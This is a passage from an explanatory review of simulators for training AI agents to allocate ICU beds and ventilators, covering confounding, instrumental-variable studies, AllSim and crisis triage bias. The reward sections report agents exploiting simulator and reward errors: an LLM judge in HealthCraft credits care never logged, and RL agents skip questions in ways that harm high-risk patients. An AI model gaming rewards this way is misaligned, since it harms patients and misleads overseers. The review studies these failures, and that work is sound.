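The same pattern appears in practice. In *Mortality analysis among sepsis patients in and out of intensive care units*, which covers 1.17 million Japanese patients with sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection), 26.2% of those in intensive care died in hospital, compared with 22.5% of the rest. Confounding can also work in the opposite direction, because doctors refuse some patients they judge too ill to benefit. In *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* (Pirracchio, Sprung and colleagues, 2011), the odds of death for admitted patients were 0.74 times those for refused patients. Adjusting for 35 characteristics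 raised the ratio to 1.25, so admission seemed to do harm. A builder therefore can't assume that raw figures are biased in a known direction.

### Assumptions, records, experts and trials

Some builders assume a value, as in the ventilator study, where every refused patient dies. An assumption is easy to see and change, but it may be wrong by any amount.

Other simulators use associations in records, adjusted for whatever the records contain. The patient world model also learns from associations. This approach gives detailed estimates that can differ from patient to patient, but they retain any confounding the adjustment failed to remove.

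Instead of relying on patient records, the simulator's builders can ask doctors how much a bed or a nurse helps a patient. Doctors notice frailty or confusion that no laboratory value captures. But they learn from the same selected patients that the records describe, and they never see how a patient they admitted to intensive care would have done on the ward. *ICU Admission Control* (Kim, Chan and colleagues, 2015) quotes an American task force that conceded that its admission criteria, "while arrived at by consensus, are by necessity arbitrary".

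A randomised trial removes confounding because chance decides who gets the care. Kim and colleagues consider it unethical to randomise individual patients to intensive care, but investigators can randomise hospitals. *Designing and conducting a cluster-randomized trial of ICU admission* describes such a trial in 24 French centres. Some centres systematically recommended intensive care for critically ill patients aged 75 or over who met certain conditions, and the others continued their usual practice. Grieve, O'Neill and colleagues (2019) report in *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients* that the programme did not reduce hospital mortality.

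That is good evidence about one policy for one group of patients, but a simulator needs $g(x)$ for everyone who might compete for the bed, including a 50-year-old just out of bowel surgery. The trial's comparison is also open to dispute. Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, point out that the French programme raised the severity of illness as well as access to intensive care, which brings back the problem of adjusting for unmeasured differences.

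### Full units as a natural experiment

When there is no suitable trial, researchers look for situations that resemble one because chance affects who gets treated. For example, whether a unit is full when a patient needs it is largely luck, and doctors admit fewer patients when the unit is full. Occupancy can therefore serve as an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that changes who gets the treatment but does not otherwise affect the outcome.

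We can suppose that the earlier 1,000 patients arrived on quiet days and that another 1,000 with the same mix of illness arrived on busy days, when doctors admitted only 50% of the severe patients and 5% of the mild ones.

| | Quiet days | Busy days |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to intensive care | 380 | 230 |
| Deaths | 157.4 | 169.7 |

The busy days bring 150 fewer admissions and 12.3 more deaths, so the estimated benefit of an admission is

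$$\frac{169.7 - 157.4}{380 - 230} = \frac{12.3}{150} = 0.082,$$

or 8.2 percentage points. Severity appears nowhere in this calculation. It compares everybody who came on quiet days with everybody who came on busy days, so it doesn't matter that the sickest get most of the beds on both.

The estimate of 8.2 points is correct for the 150 patients who get a bed on a quiet day but would not get one on a busy day, although the average benefit over all 1,000 patients is 4.6 points. The 150 include 120 severe and 30 mild patients, so their average benefit is $(120 \times 10 + 30 \times 1)/150 = 8.2$ points. The method does not measure the benefit for patients who get a bed however full the unit is, or for those who would not get one even if it were half empty. A learned policy can therefore rely on such an estimate if it only changes which borderline patients get beds, but not if it turns away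 people whom doctors have always admitted.

Four conditions must hold. Occupancy must noticeably affect admissions, which researchers can check. Patients who arrive on busy days must be no sicker than the others, though researchers can check this only for the characteristics they have measured. Doctors must not admit anyone to a full unit whom they would have turned away from an emptier one. Occupancy must affect survival only through the admission decision.

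That last condition is the most doubtful, because a hospital with a full intensive care unit may have overstretched nurses everywhere. Even small violations distort the estimate a lot. If crowding itself kills five more of the 1,000 patients on busy days, the calculation becomes $17.3/150$, and the apparent benefit of a bed rises from 8.2 to 11.5 percentage points.

There is evidence that crowding directly harms patients. In *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, a study of 102 Swiss hospitals, each extra day of high occupancy raised the odds of death by 2%. *Hospital segregation, critical care strain, and inpatient mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* links strain on critical care in New York during the pandemic to more deaths inside and outside intensive care. A wave of infection also brings sicker patients, so crowding may not explain all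 of those deaths.

Busy and quiet units can also differ in the patients they take. In *The association of NICU capacity strain with neonatal mortality and morbidity*, newborns admitted to strained units did better than others in the raw data but worse after adjustment. The strained units tended to care for less acutely ill babies. Comparing busy and quiet days within the same hospital avoids part of this problem.

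### What the occupancy studies found

Kim and colleagues used intensive care occupancy to study 70,133 patients who came through the emergency departments of 15 American hospitals. About one in ten went straight from the emergency department to intensive care. They called an intensive care unit busy when its occupancy was above its own 95th percentile an hour before the patient left the emergency department. A busy unit cut the chance of admission to intensive care by 53%.

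The researchers controlled for how full each unit was during the patient's later stay, to separate the effect of the admission decision from the effects of crowding. They argue that earlier studies using the same instrument could not do this. They also found no correlation between occupancy and their score of how ill arriving patients were.

| Outcome | Effect of admission, using the instruments | Without the instruments, admission appears to |
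|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | +0.1 points (not significant) | raise it |
| Readmission within two weeks | −3.4 points | raise it |
| Later transfer up to intensive care | −2.8 points | lower it slightly |
| Nights in hospital | −1.2 | raise them |

The reduction in readmissions is only weakly significant. The estimated effect on death is near zero, but this doesn't mean intensive care saves no lives. Doctors in these hospitals told Kim and colleagues that a full unit would rarely keep out a patient at high risk of death whom intensive care could clearly help. The estimate leaves out such patients because they get a bed whether or not the unit is busy.

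Kim and colleagues then built a simulator of a 21-bed unit from these results. They left death out because the mortality estimate was so imprecise. They calculated the best policies directly rather than training an agent, but an agent trained in this simulator would likewise have no reason to prefer a patient whose life the bed would save to one who would only go home sooner.

The best policy based on recorded information saved about \$1.9 million a year through fewer readmissions and shorter stays. A policy that also used what doctors notice but don't record saved \$8.1 million. The second figure depends on how the statistical model accounts for the unrecorded information, but it suggests that a policy trained on records alone misses much of the possible savings.

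The simulator's ranking of patients also depends on the published model's assumption that one coefficient for admission to intensive care applies to every patient. The normal curve converts this coefficient into a benefit that varies with the patient's risk. With the readmission coefficient (−0.22), intensive care lowers the risk of readmission by 3.3 percentage points for a patient whose risk on the ward is 10%, and by 7.2 points for a patient whose risk is 30%. A policy that minimises readmissions will therefore favour the second patient. This larger benefit follows from the formula, and Kim and colleagues did not estimate it separately for high-risk patients.

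Two British analyses used empty beds to study deaths among ward patients whose condition was getting worse. Harris and colleagues followed 12,380 such patients in 48 hospitals and compared admission to critical care within four hours with watchful waiting. Within 90 days, 36.7% of the promptly admitted patients had died, against 28.6% of the others. Adjusting for recorded severity removed this difference but did not show a benefit from prompt admission. When empty beds were used as an instrument for prompt admission, the estimated effect was a 7.4 percentage point reduction in mortality. The odds ratio was 0.68 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.10), so the data are also compatible with no benefit. For the 4,560 patients whom the assessor had recommended for critical care, the estimated reduction was 16.2 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 31.3).

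The raw figures show why these intervals are so wide. When the unit had at least two empty beds, 21.2% of patients were admitted promptly and 30.0% died. When it had none, 8.8% were admitted promptly and 31.6% died. Dividing the 1.6-point gap in deaths by the 12.4-point gap in admissions gives a crude estimate that prompt admission lowers the risk of death by 13 percentage points. But the unit was full for only 988 patients, so chance could easily move the gap in deaths by 3 points either way, which becomes roughly 25 points either way after dividing by the gap in admissions.

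Harris and colleagues defend the instrument by arguing that crowding inside intensive care could not affect the two-thirds of patients who never went there. The New York findings weaken that defence because deaths outside intensive care also rose with strain, although hospitals in a pandemic are an extreme case.

Grieve and colleagues returned to the same cohort and asked what transfer to intensive care does at all, early or late. They matched 4,596 pairs of similar patients, one assessed when many beds were free and the other when few were. The estimated effect on death within 28 days depends heavily on the method:

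| Method | Change in risk of death with intensive care | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | +13.1 points | +11.2 to +14.9 |
| Adjusted for recorded characteristics | +7.4 points | +5.0 to +9.8 |
| Bed availability as instrument | −4.9 points | −26.4 to +16.6 |

An agent trained on either of the first two estimates would learn to keep patients out of intensive care. A builder who chose the most precise estimate would pick one of these two, because they have the narrowest intervals. The intervals account for chance but not for confounding, so they don't show how badly biased the estimates are.

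An agent choosing between two patients needs to know how the benefit varies, and the evidence is thinnest on this question. Grieve and colleagues grouped patients by the National Early Warning Score, which rates vital signs from 0 to 20. Their estimates range from 3.7 percentage points more deaths with intensive care at a score of 0 to 25.4 points fewer at a score of 19. The interval for the sickest group is 50.6 points fewer to 0.2 points fewer. Older patients seemed to benefit more than younger ones with similar scores, but the intervals for those groups all include zero.

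### Distance as an instrument

Where patients live can also affect whether they get intensive care. Thomas Valley and colleagues (2015) used this in *Association of intensive care unit admission with mortality among older patients* to study Americans over 64 with pneumonia. According to Respiratory Therapy, their data covered 1,112,394 patients, 30% of whom went to intensive care. They compared patients who lived nearer to a hospital that used intensive care freely with those who lived farther from one. Mortality at 30 days was 14.8% with intensive care and 20.5% on a general ward, as reported in MDedge's *ICU care improves survival without raising costs*. Costs to Medicare and to hospitals did not differ significantly.

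The 5.7-point benefit applies to borderline patients, whom one hospital would admit and another would not. A simulator could reasonably use it for them, but not for a patient who obviously needs a ventilator or one well enough to go home tomorrow. The sample is large enough that chance matters less than in the British studies. The main worry is that hospitals that admit more readily may be better in other ways.

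*Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients*, a Japanese study with a similar instrument, had this difficulty. It compared intensive care with high-dependency care, which is one level below it, for pneumonia patients on ventilators. Patients living nearer to one kind of hospital were similar to those living nearer to the other, but the hospitals themselves differed. Mortality was 7.2 percentage points lower in intensive care when estimated by matching on recorded characteristics, and 10.1 points lower when estimated with the instrument. The two estimates agree in direction, unlike those from Grieve and colleagues' data, perhaps because every patient was already on a ventilator, which leaves less room for hidden differences in severity.

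Some areas of Japan have no intensive care unit. *Critical care access and outcomes in residents of inpatient-care catchment areas* compares critically ill residents of these areas with those of other areas. After adjustment, residents of areas without a unit were 11.1 percentage points less likely to receive intensive care and 0.96 percentage points more likely to die in hospital. If access to intensive care were the only relevant difference between the areas, this would mean about 8.6 deaths prevented per 100 intensive care admissions (0.96 ÷ 11.1). The areas probably differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough check, but it is in the same range as the other instrument-based estimates.

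### Nurses and waiting

To allocate nurses, an agent needs to know how a patient's risk changes as each nurse looks after more people. Comparing hospitals is a poor way to learn this because hospitals with plenty of beds also tend to have plenty of doctors and nurses, which makes their effects hard to separate. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality using systems-based factors* found that hospitals in the English health service with fewer intensive care beds had higher mortality when beds were considered alone, but the link was no longer statistically significant once other hospital features were included.

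Even an unconfounded estimate of this kind would measure the effect of a hospital's usual staffing, but an agent has to decide where to send one nurse on a given night. A study that followed the same wards from shift to shift would better inform that decision. Severity could still confound its results, because managers send extra nurses where patients are sickest.

Studies of delay face a different problem because they can leave out patients who recover or die while waiting. In *Delayed intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, patients who had waited longer for intensive care were more likely to die there, after adjustment for severity and treatment, but the analysis includes only people who reached intensive care. Harris and colleagues stress that delay can be recognized only in hindsight. Clinicians at the bedside must choose between admitting a patient now and continuing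 to watch, and a simulated agent faces the same choice.

For this reason, the study followed all 9,969 patients who were not admitted promptly, only 20% of whom went to critical care later. The 7.4-point estimate is therefore in the form a simulator needs, though it is imprecise. The study also suggests how delay harms patients. Those who were eventually admitted worsened before admission by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale of physiological illness if the unit was full when they were assessed, and by 3.1 points if it had at least two free beds. A simulator builder could use figures like these to make simulated patients deteriorate while they wait.

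### Learning each part separately

In *AllSim* (2023), Berrevoets, Jarrett and colleagues present a general method for building an allocation simulator from records shaped by an old policy, and demonstrate it on 25 years of American liver transplants. The program learns arrivals, patient and organ characteristics, and outcomes as separate parts, so a user can change one without changing the others. To imitate the pandemic, for example, the team halved the supply of donor livers and kept everything else the same.

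AllSim fits an arrival rate for each type of patient and organ, such as organs from donors aged 30 to 45, and lets the rate change over time. It then draws the details of each new arrival, such as age and body mass index, from a distribution fitted to the records. Berrevoets and colleagues do not correct for the old policy here, because that policy did not decide who needed a liver or which livers became available.

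Outcomes need a correction because the old policy decided who got which organ. The average outcome among patients who received a resource differs from the outcome a given patient would have with it. In the worked example, the average death rate in intensive care is 26%, but the risk is 30% for a severe patient and 4% for a mild one. AllSim estimates each patient's outcome with a *counterfactual model*. A simple type, the T-learner, fits one model to patients who received the resource and another to patients who did not, then applies both to every patient. An S-learner fits a single model, with the resource as one of its inputs. The liver experiments use an S-learner called OrganITE, which members of the same group had developed for matching organs to patients.

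Given the severity of each of the 1,000 patients, a T-learner would recover the true benefits of 10 points and 1 point. Without the severity data, it would return 26% and 9.5% again. Such models normally require records of everything that influenced both the allocation and the outcome. They also need similar patients who did and did not receive the resource. Berrevoets and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, but they acknowledge that AllSim inherits the assumptions of whichever model the user plugs in, which could be one based on an instrumental variable.

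These assumptions are more plausible for livers than for intensive care beds. A score calculated from laboratory results largely determines who is offered a liver, and the records contain those results. Surgeons' decisions to accept or decline an organ also matter. Admission to intensive care depends much more on what a doctor sees at the bedside.

Two other features of AllSim suit organs better than beds. AllSim treats the supply of resources as independent of the policy, but a bed becomes free only when its occupant leaves, so the choice of patients affects how many beds are available later. The ventilator agent's advantage probably came partly from this effect. AllSim also assumes that each resource must be used as soon as it arrives. This is sensible for a liver, which deteriorates within hours, but it prevents an agent from learning to hold a bed for a sicker patient.

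Berrevoets and colleagues compared three years of simulated donors with the real ones and found that average age and body mass index matched closely, which supports the arrival model. They could not make the same comparison for the outcomes of patients who would have received a liver under a new policy but never did, and a new policy's score depends on such outcomes.

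## Which harms does training in simulation prevent, and which can it hide?

Training in simulation prevents the injuries an agent would otherwise cause while it learns. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a language model practised being a doctor by holding complete consultations with simulated patients, from the first questions to the written notes. Its mistakes hurt nobody, and it made several attempts at each case in parallel, which is impossible with a real patient.

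A simulator can also expose a bad policy before it reaches a hospital. Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that is accepted as a substitute for the animal studies that precede human trials. Agents trained on records grouped into four-hour blocks scored up to 60% worse in the simulator than agents trained on the same records with their original timing. A hospital that trusted the inflated estimates from the grouped records might have started a trial in people.

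Simulation also lets researchers study shortages that a real hospital might never face and that nobody would create as an experiment. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) used the records of 3,707 admissions of patients on ventilators in and around Rochester, New York, to compare six ways of rationing ventilators. They ran 1,000 simulations of a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients.

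But repeating the simulation makes its results look more certain than they are. After 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for survival under a lottery was only 0.05 percentage points wide, compared with 3.4 points for the survival of the real patients the simulation was based on. More runs reduce only the random variation in the simulated draws. They don't test the assumption, which Herington and colleagues share with the earlier ventilator study, that every patient who is refused a ventilator dies.

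If a policy learned in simulation is wrong, it harms patients when a hospital uses it. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a policy for 5,000 patients a year and it raises their risk of death by one percentage point, causing 50 extra deaths. If 15% of these patients die anyway, the usual total is 750, and chance alone can move it by about 50 in either direction, so staff could easily miss the change. An agent learning on real patients would receive those deaths as low rewards and might correct its policy, but an agent that stops learning when it leaves the simulator would get no such feedback. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of learned simulators, credits them with reducing unsafe exploration but warns that a wrong one can amplify bias.

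### How an agent finds the simulator's errors

Any simulator's estimates are too high for some actions and too low for others. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose 25 treatments all have a true survival rate of 80%, and the simulator's estimates vary around that rate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best-looking treatment will then appear to have a survival rate of about 90%, and the extra 10 points are all error. With 1,000 treatments, the best-looking one would appear to reach about 96%, so searching more treatments raises the predicted survival rate even when no treatment is better than the others.

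This happened with the AI Clinician, one of the best-known medical agents, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt it from its public code and the records of 20,090 intensive care admissions. The AI Clinician chooses treatments rather than allocating beds, but its policy was also optimised in a model fitted to records. The model sorts patients into 750 states and offers 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The reward is 100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not.

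Ji and colleagues devised a way to help doctors find faults in such a model by choosing which simulated patients to review. One filter finds states in which the agent recommends much more aggressive treatment than usual and doctors chose that treatment at most 1% of the time. Another finds patients for whom the model predicts a far better outcome than they had. For each selected patient, the program generates five possible futures under the learned policy, and reviewers compare these with the patient's real course and the doctors' notes. They then check whether anything suspicious recurs across the whole dataset.

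The first filter identified a woman who was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had already reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors, but the agent recommended restarting both in larger doses, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. The most common treatment for patients in her state was 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressors, while the agent recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor.

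The reason was a small sample, the same problem that undermined the GYMIC simulator. Only six patients in her state had received the agent's choice, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 148 (92%) survived. At that survival rate, all six patients in a group would survive 60% of the time. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely made the agent's choice, that choice also rested on few observations, 6.4 on average. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 99 of these states, but the agent recommended them in 87.

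The second filter selected a man with advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. He died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. The model had no information about the cancer, and in all five simulated futures he was alive at 90 days on a policy of restricted fluids and vasopressors that could have done little to treat it.

Several of these simulated stays also ended within hours, which Ji and colleagues traced to how the AI Clinician's builders had prepared the data. They had cut off each record after 20 steps, or 80 hours, and attached the patient's eventual survival or death to the last remaining step. Patients who were still critically ill at that point therefore seemed to leave intensive care at once. Because the model does not account for how many steps have passed, it gives even a newly admitted, critically ill patient some chance of leaving immediately.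 Stays still ended too early when Ji and colleagues simulated the doctors' own treatment decisions, which places the fault in the model rather than in the learned policy.

The model also simulated patients leaving intensive care in an implausible condition. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and watch them before letting them leave, but 52.8% of the simulated patients who left intensive care and survived were still on these drugs. In the real records the figure was 4.9%, or 10.3% among survivors whose records had been cut off. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent rewarded only for the final outcome will exploit any shortcut in the data, including those people introduced when preparing it.

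Reading individual cases catches these errors because they look absurd to a doctor, but it would miss an error that looks reasonable. For example, a simulator that doubles patient B's benefit in the one-bed example still produces believable patients. The first filter also flags only excessive treatment. An allocation policy mostly does harm by refusing care, so a version for beds would have to flag surprising refusals too. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two patients prove nothing by themselves. The case reviews suggested what to look for, and most of the evidence came from counts across the dataset.

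### When the reward stands for the wrong thing

Training in even a perfect simulator produces a harmful policy if the reward measures the wrong thing. In eight days, a bed can serve four patients for two days each, raising each one's chance of survival by 0.02, or one patient for all eight days, raising that patient's chance by 0.30. An agent rewarded for throughput chooses the four patients. This raises its score but saves an expected 0.08 lives instead of 0.30, and nothing in the simulation records the difference.

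*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) tests how much the reward matters by training agents with five reward designs. The agents adjust a ventilator's oxygen level and breathing rate. To predict what happens next, the simulator finds the 100 most similar moments in real records, keeps those in which doctors chose the same settings as the agent, and averages the changes that followed. If doctors chose those settings in none of the 100 moments, the simulator labels the action anomalous, deducts 10 points and ends the run.

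The default reward gives points for normal vital signs, deducts points for abrupt changes and for each hour that passes, and adds 10 points if the patient meets the criteria for removing the breathing tube for six hours in a row. Failure costs 10 points. The other designs each change one part:

| Change to the reward | Main effect |
|---|---|
| No penalty for abrupt changes in settings | Slightly better scores for two of the seven learning methods |
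| No points along the way, only at the end | Patients meet the criteria sooner (16.2 hours instead of 19.9 with one method) |
| 100 points at the end instead of 10 | Patients meet the criteria sooner, but more actions are anomalous and fewer patients meet the criteria at all |
| No points at the end | More varied actions |

Oddly, a larger reward for success led to fewer successes. Chang and Kuo interpret this as a trade-off between aggressive treatment and safety. The penalty for an anomalous action apparently stayed at 10 points, which matters much less when success earns 100.

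With the default reward, one agent got 95% of the sickest simulated patients to meet the criteria, compared with 39% under a policy that imitates how often doctors chose each setting. But none of the five reward designs rewards survival or penalises having to put the tube back. A run counts as a success after six good hours, even if a real patient would fail in the seventh. One guideline that Chang and Kuo cite requires the oxygen level on the ventilator to be at most 50%. The agent controls that level, so it can meet this requirement by lowering the setting, though the patient's blood oxygen must hold up as well.

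In other simulators, the reward comes from a judge that can be wrong. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) is a simulated emergency department in which language models look up records, order tests and arrange transfers. The benchmark has 195 tasks and 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, and another language model judges 63.5% of the criteria. To check this judge, Dent replaced 44 of its criteria with fixed rules that search the log of the agent's actions. The rules and the judge disagreed on 63 of 264 verdicts. In 46 of those 63 (73%), the judge credited an action even though the log contained no successful attempt at it. A program classified the disagreements and doctors have not yet confirmed them, but a missing log entry is fairly clear evidence that the agent did not complete the action. An agent trained on such verdicts could be rewarded for care it never gave.

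Other problems in HealthCraft would matter more for training than for testing. Patients don't change between the agent's actions, so a patient with sepsis gets no worse while waiting, and an agent trained there would have little reason to hurry. Dent also added ten tasks in which the right decision is to hold back, for example by not ordering a head scan for a patient at low risk. The models met 93% of the criteria in these tasks, partly because an agent that does nothing meets any criterion like "did not order a scan". Dent concludes that the reward is not safe to train on as it stands.

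Ordinary software faults can also distort the reward. Dent fixed six between two versions, including one that marked a transfer as complete before the receiving hospital had confirmed it. After the fixes, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in average reward shrank from 0.47 to 0.09. An agent trained on the earlier version would have learned from the faulty scores.

### Losses that an average conceals

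A policy can raise the average outcome and still make things worse for a few patients. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied this in simulated cases where they could calculate the best possible decisions. The agent starts with an incomplete case, may ask about one finding at a time, and then commits to an action. Its score is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question. The table shows the effect of reinforcement learning that used only this final score, in a diagnosis task and a prescription renewal task.

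| | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, after | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Prescriptions, before | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Prescriptions, after | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

Most patients have no dangerous condition, so an agent gains a little on nearly every case by asking fewer questions. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the best policy checks four findings and then starts emergency treatment, which scores 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient without that treatment, which scored 0.17. High-risk cases make up only 2 of the 60 in the diagnosis test, so the 0.062 drop in their average score lowers the overall average by 0.002.

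Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, as Murphy and Saenz stress. The prescription test has seven high-risk cases but only one training run. In a third task, on doses of blood thinners, the score for patients at high risk of clots went up because the agent learned to treat aggressively after asking very little. The experiments show that the average score and the high-risk score can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do.

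A simulated hospital can let a model practice on rare emergencies thousands of times, but only if its builders include enough of them. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the material that first taught a model the diagnosis task. The model averaged 0.337 over 200 cases but scored −0.285 on the 14 high-risk ones. Further reinforcement learning raised the high-risk score to at most 0.092 and lowered the overall average.

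### Who loses under crisis triage scores

The losses hidden by an average may fall on a particular group. Many American crisis protocols, like New York's, rank patients by SOFA score. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) applied three such protocols to the records of 95,549 intensive care patients. Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score. In one protocol's top priority group, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients.

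The score therefore made Black patients look less likely to survive than they were. Miller and colleagues had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points to make the risks of death equal. Judged by the adjusted cut-offs, the strictest protocol would have wrongly given lower priority in 2,601 admissions of Black patients, or 15.6% of the total, if a severe shortage had left care only for the top priority group. One possible cause is that the score includes creatinine, a blood measurement that tends to be higher in Black patients than in others with the same kidney function.

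Common measures of accuracy can miss differences in a score's errors between ethnic groups. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that three scores, including SOFA, separated survivors from non-survivors about equally well in most ethnic groups. The scores predicted too many deaths in every group, especially for African American and Hispanic patients. A score can therefore rank patients correctly within each group but incorrectly when patients from different groups need the same bed.

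A score can also put a group at a disadvantage even if it predicts their outcomes accurately. In *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) studied 498 patients whom six Boston-area hospitals had scored in spring 2020 to prepare for a shortage of resources, which did not occur. The lowest priority group contained 15.2% of Black patients and 8.1% of the others. The score predicted death about as well for Black patients as for White patients, but Black patients arrived with more severe illness. In a simulated shortage where only the top priority group received ventilators, 43.9% of the Black patients who had been on ventilators died for lack of one, compared with 28.6% of the other ventilated patients. Correcting the score's predictions would not remove this gap, because prediction errors were not its main cause.

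Replacing the score with a lottery did not help either. Deaths from the shortage rose from 31.2% to 35.9% of all ventilated patients, although that difference could be due to chance. No racial group clearly benefited.

Not every study finds a racial disadvantage. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* reports no significant link between race and priority in 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues object that it compared only how many patients of each race fell into each priority group, not how many survived. In the Rochester simulation, Black and Hispanic patients received somewhat more than their share of ventilators under every protocol except the lottery. They were younger than White patients and had lower SOFA scores when ventilation began. Whether a rule looks fair in a simulation therefore depends on whose records it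 uses, so a hospital needs to test the rule on patients like its own.

Adding age to the score corrects part of the problem. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) found that SOFA alone predicted 13% mortality for patients under 40, but only 5% died. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died. Including age brought predictions much closer to actual mortality for both groups. For Black patients in the hospitals used for testing, it lowered predicted mortality only from 13.6% to 13.4%, while actual mortality was 12.0%. Many states have also removed age from their protocols, following guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights.

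### Remedies and their limits

**Hard constraints** forbid an action outright instead of deducting points for it. In HealthCraft, failing any safety-critical criterion reduces the reward to zero. Otherwise, the reward is the share of criteria met. An agent therefore can't make up for a lethal mistake with good documentation, whereas Chang and Kuo's fixed deduction had much less effect when the prize grew. But a constraint covers only the harms that someone thought to list and can detect, and it can also rule out good policies. A rule against leaving a bed empty while someone is waiting would prevent an untrained agent's worst mistakes, but it would also stop the agent in the one-bed example from holding the bed for patient B.

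**Penalties for uncertain predictions** make the agent prefer actions with plenty of evidence behind them. One simple version scores each treatment by the low end of its 95% interval. For the woman recovering from bypass surgery, the low end is about 61% survival for the agent's original choice (six out of six) and 87% for the common treatment (148 out of 161), so the agent would switch to the common treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* includes conservative Q-learning because it counteracts the high values that an agent can assign to treatments with little support in the data.

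Such penalties protect against errors from small samples but not against systematic errors in the data. Conservative Q-learning was one of the methods that did badly when Frost and colleagues grouped data into four-hour blocks, which scrambled cause and effect. In real intensive care records, when a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block, the reading usually looked like a result of the change. Collecting more records grouped this way would make the agent more confident in the error.

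The penalties also discourage good actions that are rare. Chang and Kuo had 368,169 examples to cover about 50 trillion possible situations, and they warn that their simulator may label valid actions as anomalous. This matters most in a surge, when hospitals face situations with few precedents and most need a rehearsed policy. Designers can also train an agent across varied simulators, so that exploiting an error in one doesn't work in the others.

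**Subgroup reporting** gives separate results for groups of patients whose outcomes an average might hide. Each group has to be large enough to measure. Estimating a death rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 400 patients, so if only one patient in 30 is high-risk, the evaluation needs about 12,000 patients in all. A simulator can generate that many in an afternoon, but a hospital might need years to treat them. The report should give each group's survival as well as its share of resources, since Miller and colleagues found unequal survival among patients with equal priority. Someone still has to choose the groups, and the records have to identify them. In the Boston data, 13% of patients had no recorded race. If the results show a gap, designers can add a penalty for it to the reward, as they did for the ventilator agent, but only for groups they have named.

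**Clinician review** can catch recommendations that make no medical sense, as it did with the AI Clinician. But Murphy and Saenz point out that a doctor who sees only the final recommendation may not notice that the agent reached it unreliably. For example, "Admit the man with pneumonia" could be a sensible decision or a lucky guess after a single question. Murphy and Saenz recommend showing reviewers which findings the agent requested, which of them changed its decision and what information was still missing. For a scarce bed, reviewers would also need to see the patient the agent turned away, because a wrong allocation would harm that patient, who doesn't appear in the recommendation.

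## How accurate must the simulator be?

The *transfer gap* is the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in reality:

$$G(\pi) = V_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - V_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and both values use the same measure, such as survivors per 100 patients. A positive gap means the simulator's prediction was too high.

Engineers who train robots in simulation have worked for years on the gap between simulation and reality. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) traces it to four parts of the Markov decision process: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the state changes and what the reward measures. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to agents built on large language models, and the scheme also fits hospitals.

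An observation gap arises when an agent has less information after deployment than it had in simulation. A simulator can supply every patient's true severity at every moment, but on a ward, blood results may arrive two hours late and the last recorded breathing rate may be hours old.

Actions can also work differently in a simulator than in a real hospital. A simulated admission usually takes effect at once. *Models and Insights for Hospital Inpatient Operations*, by Shi, Chou and colleagues, reports delays at the National University Hospital in Singapore both before and after staff allocate a bed, even when a bed is free. The delays are longest in the morning, probably because ward staff are on their rounds and the emergency department is crowded.

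A transition gap means the same action in the same state leads to a different future in the simulator than in the hospital. In the Singapore data, emergency patients admitted before noon stayed 3.7 days on average, and those admitted after noon stayed 4.8. A simulator that draws every stay from one distribution will free beds at the wrong times.

The reward can also differ. If the simulator scores survival to discharge, a patient who is discharged too early and dies at home a week later counts as a success.

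### What the simulation lemma guarantees

A result called the *simulation lemma* limits how far small errors at each step can distort a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a simulator and a reality that share the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward in any state. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, found by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states (the L1 distance). Then, for every policy and every starting state,

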